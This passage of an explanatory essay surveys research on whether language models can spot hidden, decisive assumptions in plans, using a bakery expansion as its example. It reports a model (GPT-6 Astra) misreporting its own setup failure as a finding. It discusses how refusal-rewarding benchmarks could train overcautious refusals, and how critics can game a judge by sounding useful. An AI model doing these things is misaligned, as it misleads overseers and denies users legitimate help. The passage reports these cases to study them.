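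Li and colleagues found that models missed more errors when spotting the conflict took some deduction, and spotting an unstated premise takes more deduction than anything in their test. On that evidence, an assistant would mention the regulars less often than it reports a contradiction in a maths problem. But the maths results could also understate how often it would speak up, because a model may reasonably treat a slip in a puzzle as a typo and quietly repair it, while taking a bank loan more seriously. The fairly cool response to Shin and colleagues' plans fits this explanation, so we can't use the benchmark scores to estimate how often an assistant would question the bakery's plan.

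The premise about the regulars may also be true, and rejecting the bakery plan would be a mistake if they are likely to stay. The owner needs an assistant that raises the problem and carries on with the task. *BullshitBench* gives only partial credit for doing this, and Lin and colleagues mark a model down for writing the query even if it points out the flaw. Refusing is sensible when a question is meaningless or a query can't be right, but a developer who trained an assistant to score well on either test might teach it to turn down the bakery owner's request.

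Current models show little sign of objecting too much by default, which is what advocates of restraint worry about. With ordinary instructions, the models in Lin and colleagues' study wrote a query for 98.8% of the sound questions and missed about two-thirds of the flaws in the others. If models treat plans the same way, the bakery owner is much more likely to get a budget with no comment than one with too many objections.

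## Can models find the weaknesses in a whole plan when asked?

Suppose the bakery owner pastes in the whole plan and asks the assistant to find its weak points. Because the owner has asked for objections, the assistant only has to decide what to object to. Researchers have given models similar tasks using grant proposals, military crises and software specifications. The models generally did better with what a document stated than with what it left unsaid.

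### Flaws in grant proposals

Like a business plan, a grant proposal has a budget, a timetable, a team and a promised result, and reviewers must judge it before any of the work is done. Thorne and colleagues took six real proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, and devised 42 ways to damage them. For example, they inflated budgets, squeezed tasks into too little time, removed key staff and deleted the explanations of acronyms. They also rewrote parts of the funder's calls for proposals so that a project no longer fitted. A model then reviewed the damaged versions.

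The model, GPT-OSS-20B, caught only 21.2% of the flaws, counting each partial catch as half. It is a small open model that the researchers could run offline to keep the proposals confidential. A stronger model would probably catch more, so the differences between kinds of flaw are more informative than the total. The table shows detection rates, calculated from the published counts, for three ways of organising the review.

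| What the flaw affected | Whole proposal in one pass | Section by section | Council of personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funder's call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Competence of the team | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

The top row probably overstates the model's ability. Thorne and colleagues planted those flaws in the calls and left the proposals unchanged. They suspect that an odd call stood out because the model had seen many in training. Budgets and timetables, which came next, contain figures that a reviewer can compare with the funder's limits or the amount of work promised.

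The model did much worse when it had to notice that something was missing. To object that a key person has left, for example, it must first work out whom the project needs. It never reported an unexplained acronym. Thorne and colleagues think that models use context to fill such gaps instead of questioning them. That habit helps when a user makes a typo, but it makes a model a worse reviewer. An assistant reading the bakery plan could likewise assume that the regulars will stay at the first shop, because the budget only makes sense if they do.

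### Dividing up the review

Reviewing the proposals section by section was clearly the best of the three methods, with an average detection score of 0.29, compared with 0.17 for both the single pass and the council. Its scores were also the most consistent. About half of their variation reflected real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single pass and 11% for the council. Most of the remaining variation was noise, so a proposal could get quite a different score if the model reviewed it again.

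The council's poor result is more surprising, since it used far more computing than a single pass and found no more flaws. Its five personas were a cost analyst, an ethics assessor, a technology evangelist, a methodological sceptic and an "impact champion". Each wrote a review, then ranked the others' reviews without knowing who had written them. A chair combined the reviews and gave less weight to unusual comments.

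One possible reason is that the chair's instructions worked against the purpose of the panel. If only the cost analyst had asked whether the new bakery would take the old one's customers, for example, that question would have looked unusual. The council's reviews were also less critical, with only 22% of their points negative, compared with 42% for the single pass.

Another likely reason is that the personas all came from the same model. In Klein's premortem story, the quiet team member knew something about laptops in the field that the others had overlooked. Five personas share the same knowledge and probably the same blind spots, whatever job titles they have. In a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Asking the models to adopt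 a scientist's persona also brought only marginal gains. A panel of models from different companies might do better, but Thorne and colleagues didn't try one.

Dividing the bakery plan into sections might not help much either. The single-pass prompts for the grant proposals often exceeded 30,000 tokens, and models reason less well over text that long, but the bakery plan fits on a page. Its weakest premise also involves two sections, the new shop's sales forecast and the old shop's profit, which each look fine alone. The owner would do better to ask how each part of the plan could damage another.

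### What a model has to infer

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested much stronger models, but asked them to write an analysis instead of reviewing one. Each model received ten to twelve documents about a fictional crisis and had to produce a "mission analysis", an early stage of military planning in which staff set out the facts, assumptions, risks and coming decisions before anyone proposes a solution. Of the 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3 did best, meeting 62% of the experts' requirements.

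The researchers sorted the requirements by where the answer could be found. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58.1% of the requirements whose answer was stated in a single document, 49.0% of those that required combining several facts, and 33.4% of those that required inferring a judgement that appeared nowhere. Every model showed this pattern.

One of the crises involves an American operation to protect civilians in Cuba. In one section of its brief, Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban regime's vulnerabilities, and in another it recommended releasing evidence of killings. Although it had all the facts it needed, it never connected them to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. A model could likewise describe the bakery's loyal customers in one paragraph and the new shop's location in the next without addressing whether one affects the other.

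Models were good at repeating the limits they were given, meeting 72% of the requirements about constraints. They met only 38% of those about upcoming decision points and 31% of those about what the commander needed to know before deciding. In the Cuban case, Claude Opus 5 asked whether an aircraft carrier group would be available but didn't link the question to the recommendation that depended on it. Likewise, asking the bakery owner "How loyal are your customers?" is much less useful than asking "Will more than 8% of your sales move to the new shop? If so, don't sign this lease."

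At least 60% of the failures were omissions, and very few involved a wrong or unsupported statement. A poor review is therefore hard to spot, since everything in it may be true. The models did make some statements that were wrong or unsupported, usually three to five per brief. A typical mistake was to present an unconfirmed report as a fact. In the bakery example, a model would make this mistake if it listed "existing customers will stay" among the plan's strengths.

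These pass rates don't show how far models fall short of people, because no human planner wrote a brief for comparison. Experts might have missed many of the judgements their colleagues listed. Some omissions were due to the 3,000-word limit, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.485 to about 0.56 when the limit was removed. More reasoning effort made little difference, changing scores by at most 0.08 and not always upwards.

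The results also depended partly on chance. One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Cuba failed to name the partner governments, while another named all seven. A plan's owner could therefore ask for the same review two or three times, in separate conversations, and combine the results. This would probably uncover more real problems, but it would also produce more false alarms to sort through.

### Asking for the assumptions

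A plan's owner might get better results by explicitly asking for its assumptions, but the answer may still be incomplete. In the military test, the instructions listed assumptions as one of 12 steps to cover, and the models met only 42% of the requirements for that step.

Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, built software specifically to find hidden assumptions, in this case behind software requirements, which are sentences describing what a program must do. They offer a formal definition:

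A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

For a requirement R, W(R) is everything a competent software architect would need to assume to build it correctly, and E(R) is the part of W(R) that the requirement states. The hidden assumptions, A(R), are what remains of W(R) after removing E(R). For the bakery, the premise that the regulars stay at the first shop would be in W but not in E, so it would belong to A.

The definition resembles Dewar's test for load-bearing assumptions, because both identify what has to be true for the thing to work. But it has no equivalent of the vulnerability test, so A would contain many premises that aren't worth mentioning, such as that the bakery's building will remain standing and that the town will keep its water supply.

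The software looks for vague words in a requirement, asks a language model to identify the assumptions behind each one, and sorts them into six categories: performance, security, scalability, usability, reliability and domain (the rules of a particular field, such as medical privacy). A person then confirms or corrects each assumption, and the software rewrites the requirement. Using Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, the software found 78% of the labelled assumptions, and 81% of those it reported matched a label. With a simple request and no examples, the same model scored 61% and 63%. Most of the improvement came from worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

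These scores look much better than those from the military test, but there are good reasons to discount them:

- **Labels.** Singh and colleagues say that they annotated the data by hand, but the procedure they describe sends each requirement to a language model, which returns the list of assumptions. The scores may therefore partly measure how well one model agrees with another.
- **Matching.** An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a label. A correct assumption in different words could fail, and a wrong one in similar words could pass. Worked examples may have helped partly by teaching the model the expected phrasing.
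- **Vague words.** The definition excludes vagueness, yet the software begins with words such as "quickly". In one example, it decides that doctors who want to update records "quickly" are assuming less than 500 milliseconds. Elsewhere in the paper, the same word implies 200 milliseconds or two seconds. These are guesses at what the writer meant.

The last problem matters most for plans. "We will open a second shop a mile from the first" is a clear sentence, so a tool that looks for vague language might ask the owner to define "busy" or "affordable" elsewhere in the plan but not question the distance between the shops.

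### Judging what matters

A list of valid criticisms can still leave out what matters most. Experienced reviewers for the British funder accepted most of the points in the grant reviews as valid. But the models leaned towards checking compliance. They raised data protection law, data governance and environmental sustainability, whereas human reviewers tended to say briefly that the ethics section was adequate and concentrate on whether the project deserved public money.

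The experts also tended to agree less with negative points than with positive ones. The correlation was weak for human reviewers' points (0.26) and stronger for the models' points (0.43 to 0.73, depending on the method). The section-by-section reviewer found the most planted flaws, but it was also the most negative, with 48% of its points critical compared with 17% for the human reviewers. It may have found more flaws partly because it made more critical points.

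The newest models are much more capable than GPT-OSS-20B, but they still seem to have trouble with judgement. Epoch AI, a research group, has been testing models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones.

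In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. It had assumed its set-up was sound and didn't check it, even after getting a striking result.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer versions of these two. None met the employee standard.

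Similarly, in political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Models seem to be improving faster at studying a given question than at doubting it. Evans also found that, without being asked, no model proposed a null hypothesis, the claim that an expected effect doesn't exist, although human scientists do so more freely. The bakery plan needs a null hypothesis, such as that the second shop may bring in no new customers and only divide the existing ones.

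None of these studies gave a frontier model a plausible business plan with one fatal premise left unstated, so we don't know how often an assistant would find the problem with the regulars. The military results suggest caution, though. The models in that work made unstated judgements roughly a third of the time. In the earlier example, where 30 of 100 plans contain a fatal premise, a reviewer that caught a third of those premises would reduce the chance that a plan it passed contained one only from 30% to about 22%.

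## Can models tell which assumptions decide the outcome?

The bakery owner may have a week before signing the lease, which is enough time to check one assumption properly. If an assistant has listed 20, the owner needs to know which one to check. It is usually the one where the findings would most change their view of whether the second shop will succeed. The value of information measures this, and researchers have begun using it to test whether models can tell a decisive question from a minor one.

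### What an answer is worth

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure the value of information in bits. They begin with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability x, the entropy is:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

This gives 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the outcome is certain. An answer is worth the amount by which we expect it to reduce the entropy:

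VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

For an assumption in the bakery plan, the symbols have these meanings:

- **p** is the chance that the second shop succeeds, before anyone checks the assumption.
- **q** is the chance that the assumption holds.
- **p₁** is the chance of success if it holds.
- **p₀** is the chance of success if it fails.

Suppose the shop has a 60% chance of success, and there is a 70% chance that the regulars stay with the first shop. If they stay, the chance of success rises to 80%, and if they switch, it falls to 13.3%. These figures are consistent, since 70% of 80% plus 30% of 13.3% is 60%. The entropy of the outcome starts at 0.971 bits. It would fall to 0.722 if the regulars stayed and 0.567 if they switched, for a weighted average of 0.675. Learning whether they stay would therefore reduce the entropy by about 0.30 bits on average. The table compares this with the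 plan's other two assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance it holds | Success if it holds | Success if it fails | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulars stay | 70% | 80% | 13.3% | 0.30 bits |
| Flour prices hold steady | 70% | 62% | 55.3% | 0.003 bits |
| The bank honours the loan | 99% | 60.6% | 0% | 0.013 bits |

The owner would learn roughly 100 times as much from finding out about the regulars as from finding out about flour, and over 20 times as much as from ringing the bank.

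The measure combines Dewar's two tests. When an answer would change the chance of success only a little, the formula comes to roughly:

VOI ≈ q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)² / [2 ln 2 × p(1 − p)]

The gap between p₁ and p₀ measures how load-bearing the assumption is, and q(1 − q) measures how vulnerable it is, since it shrinks towards zero as the assumption becomes certain to hold. Because the two are multiplied, the answer is nearly worthless if either is very low. Flour scores low because its gap is only about seven percentage points, and the loan scores low because it is 99% safe. Some other measures leave out one of these factors. Dai and colleagues note that likelihood ratios, for example, ignore how likely the event is to happen. By that measure, the loan would seem to be the owner's most important question, because the shop can't succeed without it.

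The measure differs from Dewar's tests when an assumption will almost certainly fail. Such an assumption is extremely vulnerable, but it scores low on the measure because an assistant that already knows it will fail has little left to learn. The owner still needs to hear about it. The result therefore depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. For an owner who is 99% sure that the regulars will stay, the formula values the answer at only about 0.015 bits, a twentieth of the figure above. People will tend to undervalue questions they have never thought to ask, so the assistant should use its own estimates and explain where they differ from the owner's.

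### Bits and pounds

An answer can reduce uncertainty without helping anyone decide. Suppose a successful second shop would earn £100,000 over its life and a failed one would lose £60,000. With a 60% chance of success, opening is worth £36,000 on average. If the regulars will switch, opening would lose about £39,000 on average, so the owner shouldn't open. If they will stay, opening is worth £68,000 on average. Finding out first raises the plan's average value to £47,600, so the answer is worth £11,600. By the same calculation, the answer about the loan is worth £600. The answer about flour is worth nothing, because the owner should open the shop whatever happens to the price.

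Ranking the three questions by bits or by pounds gives the same order here. But suppose success would earn £500,000. The owner should open even if the regulars switch, since a 13.3% chance of earning £500,000 outweighs an 86.7% chance of losing £60,000. The answer about the regulars still provides 0.30 bits of information, but it no longer has any monetary value unless the owner could use it to improve the plan, for example by choosing another site. An assistant that ranked assumptions by bits alone would send the owner to research something that couldn't change their decision.

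Researchers mostly measure information in bits because this doesn't require knowing what anyone stands to gain or lose. For a real plan, the assistant would have to ask the user what they stand to gain or lose.

### Scoring questions with market prices

Dai and colleagues define a crux as a smaller question whose answer should change the forecast for a larger one. Their test used 293 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a rough probability. For each question, eight models each proposed one crux that had to be settled within a given window of up to 30 days. The models could read up to ten news articles from before the window but couldn't search the web. Another model then checked later news to see whether and when each crux had been settled, and its findings agreed with human checks 92.6% of the time.

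The difficulty is that history shows only one answer to each crux. If the bakery's regulars stay, nobody finds out what the forecast would have been had they switched. Dai and colleagues get round this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a probability has moved. If the market price goes from p to p′ when the crux is settled, the crux scores:

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

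In the bakery example, news that the regulars will stay moves the forecast from 60% to 80% and scores 0.13 bits. News that they will switch moves it from 60% to 13.3% and scores 0.68 bits. Neither score equals the true value of 0.30 bits, but their average does when they are weighted by their chances of 70% and 30%. A researcher can therefore estimate how good a model's cruxes are by averaging over many questions, but not how good any single crux was. The method requires prices that don't drift predictably, and Dai and colleagues found that theirs met this condition.

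They compared the models with two reference points. Random timing is the average score for a moment picked at random from the window, which accounts for prices moving anyway. Hindsight is the score for the largest move in the window, which nobody could reliably have predicted. The last column of the table ranks the models by an alternative estimate, the simple fall in entropy.

| | Score in bits | 95% interval | Rank by fall in entropy |
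|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009–0.023 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007–0.020 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007–0.019 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003–0.020 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005–0.018 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.016 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005–0.015 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005–0.013 | 4 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006–0.009 | |
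| Hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100–0.157 | |

Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing. Even Claude Opus 4.6 closed less than a tenth of the gap between random timing and hindsight. Its average crux was about as valuable as asking whether the bank would honour the loan.

This is partly because most months bring little decisive news. Nearly two-thirds of the cruxes resolved to "No" because the event didn't happen in time, and the market barely reacts when nothing happens. A low score may therefore mean there was little to find in that window.

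The scores rose with general ability, with a correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. But that figure rests on eight models whose intervals overlap heavily. The alternative estimate also ranks the models very differently. GPT-5.4 falls to sixth, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ends in 2021, rises from last to fourth. Dai and colleagues have good reasons to prefer their main method. It is usually less noisy when prices move only a little, and the alternative can go negative. For example, when a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, people have learned a lot, but entropy has gone up. Still, the choice of method would matter less if the differences between models were large.

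### The stolen jewels

One market question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. For five of the models, the crux was whether the authorities would announce an arrest or something similar. When police arrested two suspects on 25 October, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and each of those cruxes scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. It scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after the price had already risen.

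Much of the skill evidently depends on exact wording. Dai and colleagues found many pairs of cruxes that meant nearly the same thing but had different numerical thresholds.

The jewels example also shows the weakness of using prices. A crux gets credit for any price movement around the time it was settled, even if unrelated news caused it. For the question of whether the pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, Llama 3.3 70B's crux was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. It scored 0.502 bits because the statement announced their return. Claude Opus 4.6's crux, whether they would appeal against a court ruling, was more precise but scored 0.054 bits. Averaging over 293 questions reduces the effect of this kind of luck, and using random timing shows how much credit ordinary price movements earn, but neither identifies what caused a particular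 movement.

Dai and colleagues therefore ran a check that didn't use price moves. They asked three smaller models to forecast the market questions with and without a crux and its answer. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the average score from 0.198 to 0.176. Those from GPT-5.4 helped much less, apparently because many were about announcements instead of actions.

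Another check gave less favorable results. When the main question resolved to "Yes", 44% of Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes had also resolved to "Yes", compared with 32% when the main question resolved to "No". For all eight models together, the figures were 32% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The check is rather crude because it penalizes a model for good cruxes where a "Yes" makes the main event less likely.

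The bigger limitation for someone with a plan is that these cruxes are events to wait for, like Dewar's signposts. The bakery owner would much prefer a question they could answer before signing the lease, and a model that is good at asking one kind of question might be poor at asking the other. There is also no betting market for a single bakery, so nobody could score the assistant's question this way.

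### Asking the same model many times

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) looked for cruxes without a market by having a model make the same forecast several times and examining where its answers differed. They define a crux as a question on which the forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

They compared three ways of finding such cruxes. The easiest was to ask a model to predict them before it saw any forecasts. Another was to read one finished forecast and pick out the facts it relied on. The most thorough was to compare every pair of forecasts and list the facts on which they differed.

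The main test used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts for each. All the forecasts for a game used the same set of scouting reports, so differences between them couldn't come from different web search results. The other test used 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with about 30 forecasts for each. In that test, the model searched separately for each forecast.

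To see whether the predicted cruxes matched the real disagreements, Reber and colleagues took 25 from each list, mixed them together and grouped those with the same meaning. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. They compared it with the overlap they would get if they kept the groups but shuffled the labels showing each crux's list. Suppose the predicted list has two questions about staff, which form one group, and the other list has two about customers, which form another. The overlap is zero, but shuffled labels would give an average of 67%.

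In basketball, the overlap was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% for shuffled labels. On Metaculus, it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9%. The shuffled figures show how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same pool of questions, and the lists clearly didn't. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, the model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive, but they actually disagreed about matters such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The lower overlap therefore doesn't mean that the models did worse than guessing, since a list of questions about the weather would have scored zero.

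The predicted cruxes were vaguer, but that explains only part of the gap. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes, the model produced them, and the gap in basketball shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points. The gap shrank only because the figure for shuffled labels fell, while the overlap stayed at about 17%.

Reading a single finished forecast worked better. In basketball, the overlap was 18.8%, against 25.1% for shuffled labels, and on Metaculus it did about as well as shuffled labels. But one forecast still missed many of the basketball cruxes found across the whole set. Reber and colleagues conclude that for important decisions there is no substitute for sampling many answers.

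### Disagreement is not importance

Reber and colleagues tested whether a model can predict where its own forecasts will disagree, not whether those forecasts are correct. In one of their examples, if every forecast about Frontier Airlines assumes the airline has the same amount of cash, its cash position isn't a crux by their definition, even though it could decide whether the airline goes bankrupt. Similarly, if nine forecasts for the second bakery all assume the regulars will stay, comparing them won't reveal that assumption. The method finds what a model is unsure about, so it can miss an assumption that every forecast shares, which may be the most dangerous one in the plan.

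Their scoring also gave every crux equal weight, so a model that missed ten trivial disagreements would score worse than one that missed the only disagreement that mattered. Reber and colleagues suggest weighting each crux by its value of information, but haven't yet tried it.

These tests mostly used small models. GPT-5.4 nano did every job in the main basketball test, and three open models that repeated it also fell short, by about 7 to 16 points. On Metaculus, the much stronger GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes, but it had to predict the disagreements of a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, without seeing what that model had found on the web. It had little way to predict, for example, that some forecasts would mention a rival airline's recent bankruptcy. No frontier model has been tested on predicting its own disagreements from the same evidence.

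Sampling can still be useful for a plan if the owner turns the plan into a forecast. They could open nine separate conversations, paste the same plan into each, and ask for the probability, with reasons, that the two shops together will earn more after two years than the first shop earns now. They could then give all nine answers to an assistant and ask which facts the answers disagree about. In basketball, five forecasts produced 61% of the distinct cruxes that all nine produced, so even a few would help. Comparing the forecasts for one game cost an estimated six to eight US cents, on top of the cost of the forecasts themselves.

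Disagreement about the regulars would be a good reason to ask them, but agreement would be much weaker evidence that the premise is safe to rely on.

### Premortems for models

A premortem seems to help people think of better reasons why a plan might fail, so it is natural to ask a model to do one. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts, including a premortem, with a plain request for a forecast. For the premortem, the model had to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely happened, explain why, and then do the same for the event not happening. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 questions with each prompt.

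The premortem improved the Brier score by 0.008, which is small next to typical scores of around 0.21 and well within chance. Most of the other prompts also made little difference. In the main analysis, only two had a significant effect, and both made forecasts worse. These were the prompts to reason with Bayes' rule and to propose five answers and choose the best. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No combination significantly improved accuracy in either of their analyses after they corrected for the number of tests.

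Premortems tend to make people less confident, but after this prompt the models' forecasts were slightly more confident, averaging 15.4 points away from 50% instead of 13.4. This may be partly because the models had to explain success as well as failure, whereas people doing Klein's exercise explain only failure.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested the final probability but didn't assess the reasons, which are what a premortem is supposed to produce. A model could give the bakery plan the same 60% chance before and after a premortem but mention the regulars only afterwards. Reber and colleagues included a premortem among their 11 prompts for predicting cruxes on Metaculus, but they pooled the results, so we can't tell whether it did better than the others.

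*SIMMER* (2026), a newer paper, is more encouraging. It tests the plans that models write for themselves, looking for mistakes that cause trouble only later. A prompt that made GPT-5.4 work through a set of look-ahead checks before writing each plan prevented an average of 1.48 failures per plan across 100 tasks. Failures that couldn't be undone fell by about a third, from an average of 0.55 per plan. The checks were much more specific than an instruction to imagine failure, because they named the kinds of trouble to look for. They may also work better where actions have fairly predictable consequences than where the result depends on what customers decide. For a business plan, "Check whether each new source of income reduces an old one" would probably be more useful than "Do a premortem".

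### What stronger models may change

All these results come from models that newer ones have surpassed, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought that models couldn't compete with the best humans, but now thinks they are close.

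Better forecasting should make an assistant better at estimating p, the chance that the bakery succeeds. To rank the assumptions, it also needs p₁ and p₀, the chances of success if an assumption holds and if it fails. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A model can get p exactly right and still miss the crux, and a forecasting tournament that scored only p would not reveal the mistake. Suppose a model correctly gives the second shop a 60% chance of success and the regulars a 70% chance of staying, but estimates a 66% chance of success if they stay and 46% if they switch. These figures are consistent with one another, but they put the value of learning whether the regulars will stay at 0.025 bits, about a twelfth of its true value.

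Writing a clear question already seems to be easier for models than choosing one that matters. In the test by Dai and colleagues, at least 86% of every model's cruxes were clear enough to settle, including those from weaker models that did no better than random timing and couldn't reliably choose a question that mattered. However, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published earlier in 2026, reported that leading models still struggled to write clear forecasting questions on complex topics, sometimes assuming that data existed when it didn't. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter.

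The correlation with general ability suggests that newer models would choose better, and developers may be able to speed up that improvement by training models on later events. Dai and colleagues couldn't easily test the latest models, because their training data may include the outcomes. A test using questions whose outcomes aren't yet known would avoid this problem.

The sampling method may find fewer disagreements as models improve. If a stronger model gives more consistent forecasts, they will differ less, whether the model has become more accurate or only more confident in its mistakes. An owner could guard against this by asking models from different companies, or by asking how likely each assumption on the list is to hold and how likely the shop is to succeed if it does and if it doesn't. The owner could read the answers in a minute and see whether the assistant thought that losing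 the regulars would hardly matter.

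## How critic models are trained

If an assistant misjudges which assumptions matter, its developer could try to train it to judge them better. Most of the relevant research is on critic models, which find faults in a piece of work. Developers usually train critics with reinforcement learning, and the hard part is choosing the reward. No program can check whether an objection to a business plan is right, so developers reward something they can measure, and a critic may learn to produce that without becoming more useful.

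### Recognising a flaw and stating it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to train critic models. People wrote criticisms of short summaries, and the models learned to imitate them. In one test, some people wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and others looked for faults. Those who could see eight criticisms from the model found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. The help didn't lead them to accept many more bad points, as the people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 71% of the assisted group's criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the other group's.

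Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model's written criticisms cover every flaw it can detect. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a criticism of each answer and a person judged how serious each criticism was. If the estimates pick better answers than the criticisms do, the model can detect flaws that its criticisms leave out.

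For summaries, the estimates picked better answers than the written criticisms did, and the gap was about the same in larger models as in smaller ones. The same happened with a logic puzzle, but the written criticisms did better on addition and reading comprehension. Part of the gap for summaries may exist because a model could recognise a careless writer's style and expect a flaw without knowing what it was. These were 2022 models that had learned only by imitation, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current assistants. But the gap is a good reason to reward a critic for naming the problem. The bakery owner wouldn't know what to check if an assistant gave the plan a low mark without mentioning the regulars.

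### Training on planted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write criticisms that the reward model rated highly.

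A version of CriticGPT trained only on unaltered code did much worse than the one trained with planted bugs, probably because contractors who had no known bug to look for agreed less about which criticism was best. The version trained with planted bugs caught more of them than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. When the code contained ChatGPT's mistakes, contractors preferred the model-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimated that matching CriticGPT on planted bugs without the extra training would take a model with about 30 times as much pretraining.

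CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and complained about trivial ones, more often than people did. The longer a criticism, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off after training, with a search. For each piece of code, the model produced 28 criticisms of different lengths, and the software chose the one with the highest total:

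total = predicted rating + m × number of comments

The developer sets m, the bonus added to a review's score for each objection. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a review of the bakery plan whose only objection is about the regulars, 1.7 to one with four objections and 0.5 to one with ten. If m is zero, the owner sees the single objection. If m is 0.15, the totals are 2.15, 2.3 and 2.0, so the owner sees four. If m is 0.3, the review with ten objections scores highest, at 3.5, so the owner sees all ten. The developer can therefore make the critic raise more or fewer objections without retraining it. The search doesn't determine how many objections the owner should see, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know the best setting for code either.

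People working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance between finding real bugs and avoiding invented ones than any setting of m. They found about as many bugs as the model alone, but removed some of the ones it had invented. This depends on a reviewer who can recognise a bad objection, as a bakery owner often can. An owner with a fixed-price flour contract, for example, can dismiss a warning about flour prices in seconds.

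CriticGPT had some success beyond code. It criticised ChatGPT answers, mostly on other subjects, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no criticism marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that much. The critic evidently found real faults, but most of its complaints were minor or mistaken.

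### Rewarding criticism that sounds good

The simplest way to reward a critic model is to have a judge rate the criticism itself. The critic can score well by sounding specific, thorough and constructive, even if no one could use what it wrote.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared how highly a critic's comments were rated with how much they improved the text. One model wrote a text, a critic commented on it, and the writer revised it. In five comparisons, they replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion parameters. A judge model rated the larger critics' comments 0.10 to 0.33 points higher out of ten, but the revised texts gained only an extra 0.02 to 0.15 points. Giving the same comments to a larger writer added 0.31 to 0.56 points to the revised texts' scores.

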